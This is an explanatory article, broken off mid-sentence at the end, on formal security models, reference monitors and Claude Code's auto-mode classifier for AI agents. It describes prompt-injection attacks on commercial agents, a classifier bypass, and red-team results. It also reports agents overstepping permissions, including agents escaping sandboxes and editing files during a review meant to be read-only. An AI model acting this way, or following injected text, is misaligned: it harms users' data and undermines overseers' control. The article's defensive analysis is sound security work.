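# Formal security models for granting autonomous AI agents access to sensitive systems

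## What has to be justified before an agent gets access

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out its own steps towards a user's goal. Agents now read private mail, run commands on people's computers and change companies' live systems, and in each case somebody first had to give them access. Computer security researchers have studied a similar decision since the 1960s, when users with different rights began to share one machine and its owners had to let untrusted programs run beside important data. That work produced the formal security model, which is a precise description of a system, an attacker and a property, with an argument that the property holds. People who install an agent often proceed more informally, by trying it, seeing that it behaves well, and letting it do more.

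Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told developers at a question-and-answer session in January 2026 that he had resolved not to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to his computer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he gave in after two hours because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". Codex's default access is much narrower. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent starts with no network access, the operating system confines it (typically to the folder it is working in), and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Full access removes those limits. Altman did not recommend following his example. He worried that because failures are so rare and the convenience is so great, people will stop guarding against failures that are "maybe catastrophic" when they happen, and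 he thought the security infrastructure for this did not yet exist.

An owner could justify giving an agent access in two ways. The first is a track record, meaning behaviour observed in tests or in use and offered as evidence of future behaviour. Altman relied on two hours of observation, and a more careful owner might ask for two years. The second is a formal security model enforced outside the AI model, so that the agent cannot cause the worst outcomes however it behaves. An owner can also combine the two by setting limits that do not depend on the track record, then using the record to decide how much the agent may do within them.

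### An assistant with a mailbox

Suppose a retailer connects a language model to its customer mailbox. The assistant reads the company's mail, sends replies and issues refunds. The authority of the manager who installs it is everything she can read, change or cause in the company's systems, including the payroll folder and refunds of any size. The grant is the part of that authority she hands to the assistant for its task, with the conditions attached. A policy states precisely which actions and data flows the grant permits, for example refunds of up to £50 and only to the card that paid for the order.

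Suppose a stranger sends in an ordinary complaint, with a paragraph below it telling the assistant to collect other customers' letters and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, the attacker also puts a command in a field meant for data, but programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, with no internal boundary between instruction and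 data for a programmer to enforce. Training a model to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking the outside material as data, makes the attack harder, but David C expected that neither would ever stop it entirely.

The manager can still limit the damage. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, so the assistant gets no access to payroll. Complete mediation means checking every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. This second principle is easy to break by accident. If the assistant issues refunds through a tool that checks the amount, but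 also has a web browser logged in to the payment provider's site, it can issue refunds on the site without that check.

### The reference monitor and the access matrix

The component that does the checking has a standard description, which goes back to a study for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computers, and the panel took as its threat a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run programs of his own. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that every reference by any program to any data, program or device pass through a reference monitor, which compares it with a list of authorised references. He set three requirements:

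- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, to show what they exclude. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

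The list that the monitor consults is usually pictured as an access matrix, which Anderson took from Graham and Denning. Subjects, meaning users and programs that make requests, have the rows, and objects have the columns. For the retailer it might look like this:

| | Customer mailbox | Outgoing mail | Refund system | Payroll folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | read, delete | send | issue, cancel | read |
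| Assistant | read | send | issue | none |
| Payroll program | none | send | none | read, write |

The monitor lets subject s perform operation a on object o only if a belongs to M[s, o], the entry in row s and column o of the access matrix. If the assistant's entry for payroll does not include read, its attempt to read payroll fails whatever the cause, whether an injected paragraph, a mistake, or a direct order from a manager.

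The matrix lets the assistant read the mailbox and send mail, however, so the assistant could forward every customer's letter to a stranger. Preventing this requires conditions on the content of each request, as well as information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence and who may receive it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea "putting strings on information" after its release, and in 1975 they described the computer systems that did it as rare and incomplete.

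The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security property to hold. At the retailer, this includes the refund check, the policy, the order database the check consults, the password store and the operating system. It excludes the language model only if no part of the check depends on the model's assessments. If the manager tells the assistant to use its own judgement about which refunds are suspicious, and adds no other safeguard, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base.

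### The confused deputy

A monitor can check every request correctly and still permit the wrong thing, because a program may be using authority that someone else gave it for another purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so staff had given it a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing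 records.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permissions. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. He noted that refusing the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and refusing the whole directory could have blocked users with legitimate access from putting output there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, so a user who cannot write to the billing file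 has no capability for it to pass on.

An agent that works under its user's full login reproduces the compiler's situation. The request comes from the stranger's letter and the authority from the manager's login. The mail server checks only the login and correctly finds that the manager may forward mail. Tymshare's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at different points in the code, so a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. A language model receives the manager's instructions and the stranger's paragraph in the same stream of text, so a programmer has no separate points at which to attach authority. David C therefore called language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and advised developers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He also passed on a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison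 and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If an assistant handling a customer's letter can only answer questions about his own order and issue a refund due on it, an injected paragraph gains him very little, because he was already entitled to both. However, the assistant also cannot look at a second customer's letter to see whether both complain about the same faulty batch, as a human clerk readily would.

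### What makes a security model formal

A list of rules is a policy. It becomes part of a formal security model only when someone also defines the system and the attacker, states a property precisely, and argues that the property holds under listed assumptions. A small model for the retailer could include an attacker who can send any number of messages with any content but cannot alter the order database, the monitor or the policy. The property is that no single refund exceeds £50 and each refund goes to the card that paid for the order, whatever sequence of messages arrives and whatever the language model outputs. The argument is that only the monitor holds the credential that the payment provider accepts, and that the monitor's code checks the amount and card before each payment. The assumptions are that the provider accepts no other credential, the order database is accurate, and the code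 works as the argument describes.

Because the property covers "every output of the language model", the argument for it doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how it has behaved, and it still holds if a new model replaces the old one. But the property rules out only what its wording covers. It permits two hundred refunds of £50 on the same order, because the manager wrote "single refund" and forgot to cap the total.

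For a real system, Anderson asked first for a proof that the modelled system is secure, and then for a demonstration that the system as built corresponds to the model. He did not think testing could replace either. If one of the Air Force's "tiger teams" ever failed to break into a system, he wrote, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. An owner learns even less from everyday use. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that design errors that open an unwanted path go unnoticed because ordinary users do not try improper paths.

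Discussions of agent security often conflate three claims: that the AI model behaves well, that the policy is right, and that the system enforces the policy. Altman's two hours are relevant only to the model's behaviour. Whether the policy is right depends on what the company wants, which no proof about the monitor can settle. Whether the system enforces the policy can be checked by inspection and proof.

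Two incidents from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and other institutions, show that one of the claims can hold while another fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`. Text hidden in a code file induced the agent to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs. The approval rule was enforced as written, but its makers had failed to include `ping`. With Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, enforcement failed. The agent could edit the settings file that determined which commands could run automatically, so injected text could have the agent rewrite the rules. In both cases the model also misbehaved, and a model that ignored the hidden text would have caused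 no harm. This makes relying on good behaviour attractive, but it is also risky, because no other safeguard stopped the attack when the model failed.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the AI model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. "Untrusted" is weaker than "hostile" here, because the security argument assumes nothing about how the model behaves, whether it resists manipulation, or whether it has bad aims of its own. The monitor must therefore also withstand deliberate attack by the agent it controls. The goal is to prevent prohibited actions whatever their cause, and an attempt that the monitor blocks does not count as a violation.

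The case for this is partly historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers robust against manipulated pictures, and attackers kept getting round the defences. Attackers on language models have so far had the same success without much more effort. The case is also structural. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, considered using a language model as the reference monitor and supposed that it correctly denies unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, after a hundred attempts, and about 95 per cent after three hundred. A real attacker also learns from each refusal, so assuming independence probably makes the defence look stronger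 than it is.

As evidence, the position paper lists the security principles that each of eleven attacks on commercial agents violated. In that list, "tamper resistance" means nobody can alter the trusted computing base, and "human weak link" means a design failed to allow for people who misread a prompt or misconfigure a policy.

| Attack | What happened | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message led the assistant to gather mail and hide it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
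| Devin, exposed ports | A web page led the agent to publish its file system online | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory | A document planted lasting instructions that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings and ran an attacker's code | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole a login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
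| Terminal DiLLMa | Model output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page led the agent to copy personal data to an attacker's site | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | Injected text led the agent to send out stored secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor | A support ticket led the code editor to leak credentials | Least privilege, information flow |
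| Claude Code | A code file led the agent to leak keys through address lookups | Least privilege, information flow |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led the agent to paste a hostile command into a terminal | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

The Copilot case closely resembles the retailer's. An attacker sent a message with hidden instructions, and the user asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot then searched the user's other mail, encoded what it found in invisible characters, and placed them in an ordinary-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. Summarising one message does not require searching the whole mailbox, so access granted only for that task would have stopped the attack at its first step. A check on each action could also have blocked the search. Even if both had failed, a rule against private mail flowing into links to outside sites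 would have stopped the last step. The position paper acknowledges that filtering links currently gives incomplete protection, because nobody can list all the safe web addresses in advance.

All eleven attacks violate secure information flow, six violate least privilege, three violate complete mediation, and two violate each of the remaining principles. These counts deserve some caution because the paper's descriptions of the attacks include violations missing from its summary, namely least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack and both complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor. The paper also defines information flow violations broadly enough to cover any case in which outside text steers a privileged action, so every attack was bound to count as one. The sample is narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from write-ups by one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace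 the Red is among the paper's listed affiliations. The paper argues that the principles would have stopped these attacks, but it does not test this by building the defences and running the attacks against them. It does show that working products lacked protections that textbooks have recommended for fifty years.

### The case for trusting a record

The case for relying on an agent's record instead of proof can start with how organisations treat people. A firm checks a new bookkeeper's references, watches her first months and widens her authority as she does well, without ever proving that she will not steal. Anderson's study also relies on this kind of trust. The closed military systems of his time guarded against insiders by clearing every user to the level of the most secret data on the machine, and the secure query system he thought feasible on existing computers required designers and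 maintainers who were "cleared and of the highest reliability". People have to write the monitor and choose its policy, so every formal argument ultimately depends on people who are trusted because of their vetting and their record. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that contracts or a code of ethics are sometimes enough protection, and offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

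A policy also cannot anticipate every task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The right policy is easy to state, since the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. But if the user then asks for a summary of the issue, and the issue depends on another one, a helpful agent would read both. An Android developer knows in advance what an app does and can declare its permissions, whereas an agent puts its program together as it runs. Many of the rules that a company cares about, such as not sharing sensitive data, also depend on terms that formal policy languages cannot define. Hardy saw the difficulty of extending a policy to cover new cases when Tymshare kept revising its file access rules. Each clause added to permit a new kind of access opened holes in programs that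 had been secure, each restriction broke legitimate programs, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

Strict rules can also block reasonable requests. The retailer's policy, for example, forbids refunding a customer to his new card even when the old one has expired. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that controls outside the model can reduce performance and usefulness, and that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks. Users also turn off controls they find tiresome. The Cursor attack worked only where a developer had disabled the confirmation step, and Altman gave up his restriction within an afternoon. Enforced controls can fail too, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face.

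The comparison with employees is weakest where the assistant reads incoming mail. Clearance protected the Air Force's closed systems because everyone who could enter anything into the machine was cleared. Anyone who knows the retailer's address can send text to the assistant, so the company is running what Anderson called an open system, however carefully it has vetted the assistant. A spotless year shows only how the assistant handled that year's letters, and perhaps none of the senders tried to manipulate it. Firms also limit trusted employees. A bookkeeper with twenty good years still needs a second signature on a large payment, so that no single deception is enough to get it approved. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for requiring two keys.

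The objection about unforeseen tasks is harder to answer, and the position paper treats writing correct policies as an open research problem. A policy can still be useful without settling every case. The retailer's rule cannot recognise an honest customer with a new card, but it can hold his refund until a clerk has reviewed it. How well this works depends largely on the number of such cases each day, because a clerk with too many may approve them all unread, which leaves the decision to the assistant.

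## Claude Code: from asking permission to an automatic check

Anthropic's Claude Code works in a programmer's terminal, where it can edit files, run shell commands and reach the network with the programmer's own authority. By default, it originally waited for the programmer to approve each file write and command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 launch post for the replacement, called this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that it prevented programmers from starting a large task and walking away. Programmers could avoid the approval prompts in two ways. They could use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, but had to configure it for each new tool. They could also start Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which removed the prompts without adding another safeguard.

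In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions before they run. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on the Team plan, then made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider from version 2.1.283. Aleinikov (2026) described that version in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Unattended scripted runs still start with manual approval unless their owner chooses otherwise.

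### How users loosen control with experience

Users had already been relaxing the old default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 interactive Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

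Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust" and the two trends together as a change of method: as users gain experience, they move from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, thousands of people used the agent's track record as a justification, widening its permissions because earlier sessions had gone well. But the figures also fit other explanations, some of which Anthropic raised itself. The old settings forced everyone to start with manual approval, so part of the rise may be people getting round to changing a setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session, in which case the experienced group was more trusting from the start.

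Interrupting an agent is also a weaker safeguard than approving its actions in advance, at least for harm that nobody can undo. A user who is watching can stop a clumsy code rewrite halfway through, but interrupting doesn't help once the agent has published a password. The longest turns leave plenty of time for such harm to happen unwatched. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a terminal for that long.

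### Approval fatigue

Approval in advance has a weakness too, because people who face many similar requests stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic's better evidence is that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, though a programmer may reject a plan because she dislikes the design, not because she thinks it is dangerous.

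By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active terminal users had written their own rules to approve shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or another general-purpose language to run, which in practice permits almost anything.

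Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same habit, and also that approval prompts can leave out what users need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents and filesystems, examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it, in which case reading it more carefully would not help.

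Asking for approval of more actions can even reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers whose attention declines with each question, making them more likely to approve actions without thought. In that model, the safest policy is to ask about fewer actions than possible. The reviewers were simulated, and the result depends on how quickly they tire.

### How auto mode decides

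Claude Code takes each action through a fixed order of steps, and the first step that applies settles the matter.

1. The program compares the action with written permission rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt for the user, and an allow rule normally lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, reading files and editing files in the working folder go ahead. The user gets a prompt the first time the agent reads a file elsewhere.
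3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and looks for another way.

Several exceptions keep the agent from expanding its own permissions. When auto mode starts, it suspends allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier checks any attempt to write to certain files, including Claude Code's own settings, even if an allow rule covers it. The classifier also ignores custom rules in the project folder, since a stranger could plant them in code the programmer downloads. These exceptions make it harder for injected text to change the rules, as it did with Amp.

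The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, first gives a yes or no. The model reasons through the case at length only if the filter flags the action. Both stages receive the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents so that injected text could not reach it directly. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", the classifier does not receive the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user never requested. Withholding this information means the classifier sometimes lacks context. For example, if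 the agent cancels a job called abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

Auto mode's policy is written in ordinary sentences and has four tiers. "Hard deny" rules come first, and by default they forbid sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users cannot override these rules within auto mode, so they must leave the mode or run the command themselves. "Soft deny" rules cover dangerous actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as deploying to production or a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. A soft deny can be overridden by a listed exception or by a specific request from the user, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

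Even a hard deny rule is a sentence that a language model interprets, so for actions that must never run, Anthropic tells organisations to use a deny rule in the permission system. Ordinary program code applies that rule before the classifier runs. Individual developers can add exceptions that override the organisation's soft denials, so Anthropic's documentation describes the combination as "not a hard policy boundary". A limit that the user sets in conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker still, because the classifier rereads the conversation at each check and the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session.

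Two other safeguards work alongside the classifier. A probe screens web pages, files and tool outputs before the agent reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context but still passes the material on. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying until an attempt succeeds. A scripted run has no user to ask. The March version ended such a run at the limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer caps the number of attempts in scripted runs.

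### Danger recognised, consent misread

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

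The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms, which made the product bearable to use, but it also let through more than twice as many real oversteps. Anthropic called the resulting 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number". That rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an independent paper, cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which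 automated permission systems also missed some oversteps when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. A deny rule against force-pushes would work without interpreting the user's request, but it would also block force-pushes that the user wanted.

### The classifier against human reviewers

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

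| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If both the classifier and the human reviewers had needed to approve each command, 110 dangerous commands would still have got through, compared with 116 with the classifier alone. The reviewers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed (about 5 per cent), a lower rate than for the other dangerous commands, so an owner cannot assume that a person will catch what the classifier misses.

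The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of fatigue, but it explains only part of the failure, since testers who had barely started already missed about five dangerous commands in six. Perhaps they did not understand the commands, or did not care much, since they were not working on their own projects and a mistake would not have affected them. A programmer whose own database is at risk may look harder, but the experiment did not measure this. Anthropic also reported no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100 per cent of the dangerous ones.

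Anthropic's data from real use avoid the artificial setting but have other problems. They come from sessions that its safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, which a language model graded for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

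These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. They may keep manual approval on precisely because their work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions and five serious harms, but the safety systems flagged 80 of the manual sessions and 200 of the automatic ones. The rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.5 per cent, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic did not report that the flagging worked this way, but percentages of flagged sessions cannot rule it out. The grader's mistakes add further uncertainty, particularly because it had to judge what a user had asked for, and the classifier often got that kind of question wrong in March.

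The vendor designed these comparisons, chose which results to publish and had a commercial interest in the answer. Still, the gap in the controlled experiment is so wide that a classifier probably does catch far more than people who are clicking through prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, whose rule about lowering a model's privileges David C had passed on, agreed that constant approvals do not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation.

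### Tests with attackers

Attackers, unlike ordinary mistakes, adapt to the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

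Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These figures include the attacks that Anthropic had worked on, so the retest on unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new ones. Apollo built the attacks to find auto mode's weak points, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use. It is more relevant to the risk from attackers who search for weak points in the same way.

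Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. It wrote 72 scenarios, ran each ten times, and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm such as leaked data or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with that product's own automatic review. OpenAI had released a newer version of the review by the time Anthropic published.

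The result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. With all permission checks off, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, or about two in 2,160 if the three models faced 720 each. The models' own behaviour therefore left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Codex gives a clearer measure of what an automatic check can add, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts with full access, and the review cut that by more than two thirds. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a clean result is little evidence of protection against an attacker who prepares for the current model and its classifier.

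Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the independent researcher Johann Rehberger found a way past the classifier later in August. Rehberger said the method worked most of the time. He concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox, with limited network access and no access to passwords or keys, and Willison agreed.

### A reviewer inside the trusted computing base

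These tests compared auto mode with people who approve almost everything, or with no check at all, and it does well against both. None of them compared it with an enforced boundary. A sandbox with no route to the outside network stops a leak whether or not anybody recognises it, but the classifier can stop only the leaks it detects. The classifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any property that depends on its decisions. Anderson required that a reference monitor can be analysed completely, and nobody can do that for a large language model.

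The argument for using the classifier anyway is that much of what a programmer cares about is hard to write down beforehand. Uploading a report may be routine or a leak, depending on where it goes. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Blanket bans on uploads and on granting access would have stopped both actions, but also a lot of ordinary work. The classifier can also catch an omission like the one with `ping`, if the command reaches it for review.

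Claude Code's sandbox can be combined with auto mode, but in its usual configuration the sandbox's boundary depends partly on the classifier. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands have no network access by default, but the agent can name the addresses a command needs, and if the classifier approves, the sandbox opens them for that command. The agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox unless the owner turns on a stricter setting. An owner who wants a limit that holds however the agent and the classifier behave would need to turn on that setting and impose a network restriction that the classifier cannot lift, for instance by running the whole agent in a separate virtual machine.

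For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Reviewers in the August experiment missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands, but examining one change to a familiar system is a different task from answering the fiftieth prompt of a session, and the experiment did not measure how well engineers do the former.

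## What a clean record can and cannot prove

Claude Code's users loosened its controls as they each saw fit, at their own pace. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance for companies, has tried to turn the same idea into a procedure in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). An agent starts with read-only access, and its owner widens that access in stages as the agent builds up a record. The framework draws on Zero Trust, an approach to network security in which no user or machine gets access merely for being inside the company's network. The Alliance adds that an agent can earn trust through its behaviour, provided the owner keeps checking.

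### From Intern to Principal

The framework has four levels, named after job titles because the Alliance wants companies to think of agents as "digital employees".

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum record before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report | Watch continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks, over 95% of recommendations accepted |
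| Senior | Carry out approved types of action | Receive a notice afterwards | 8 weeks, over 99% accuracy |
| Principal | Act on its own within one domain | Set strategy and handle edge cases | No higher level |

Each promotion also requires a clean incident record (no critical incidents at the current level), evidence of business value, a security check and sign-off by the agent's owners. The security check always includes a vulnerability assessment. Penetration testing is added before promotion to Senior, but adversarial testing is compulsory only before promotion to Principal. The Alliance considers issuing customer refunds within limits a suitable job for a Senior agent, so the retailer's assistant could start paying refunds unsupervised before its owner had to put it through adversarial testing.

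Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. RuleMesh, a compliance software vendor, describes more detailed rules in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026). By its account, an agent at any level returns to Intern after one critical incident and drops one level after three minor ones in the same evaluation period. The owner must also restart the evaluation whenever the underlying model changes.

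In addition to the record, the framework requires lists of permitted resources and actions, caps on the effect of a single action, and a switch that stops the agent within a second. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the framework, points out in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (2026) that three of its five elements deal with what happens after prevention fails. The agent's actual permissions have to enforce these limits. When RuleMesh gave three coding agents a compliance review that it intended to be read-only, two of them edited source files.

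The framework is gaining institutional support. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported that the Alliance had agreed to take over stewardship of the framework from Woodruff, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) makes it part of a wider governance scheme. Evidence that it works is harder to find. In *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), Microsoft graded its own governance toolkit and found that it fully met 18 of the framework's 25 requirements and partly met the other seven. One gap was that the toolkit kept its baseline of an agent's normal behaviour only in memory, so the baseline was lost between sessions. The assessment covered which controls exist but did not measure how often agents fail.

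The Alliance's example is an unnamed healthcare IT team whose staff approved more than 95 per cent of a Junior agent's recommendations without changes. The Alliance doesn't report how many recommendations there were, or how many of the approved ones were wrong. An acceptance rate also depends on the reviewers. Claude Code users approve permission prompts often enough to meet the 95 per cent threshold, according to Anthropic's August figure, yet Anthropic's paid testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through. The Alliance lists approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level, but approvals that result from fatigue still count in an agent's favour under its criterion.

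### The failure rate behind a clean run

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, and one task's outcome has no bearing on another's. The probability of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

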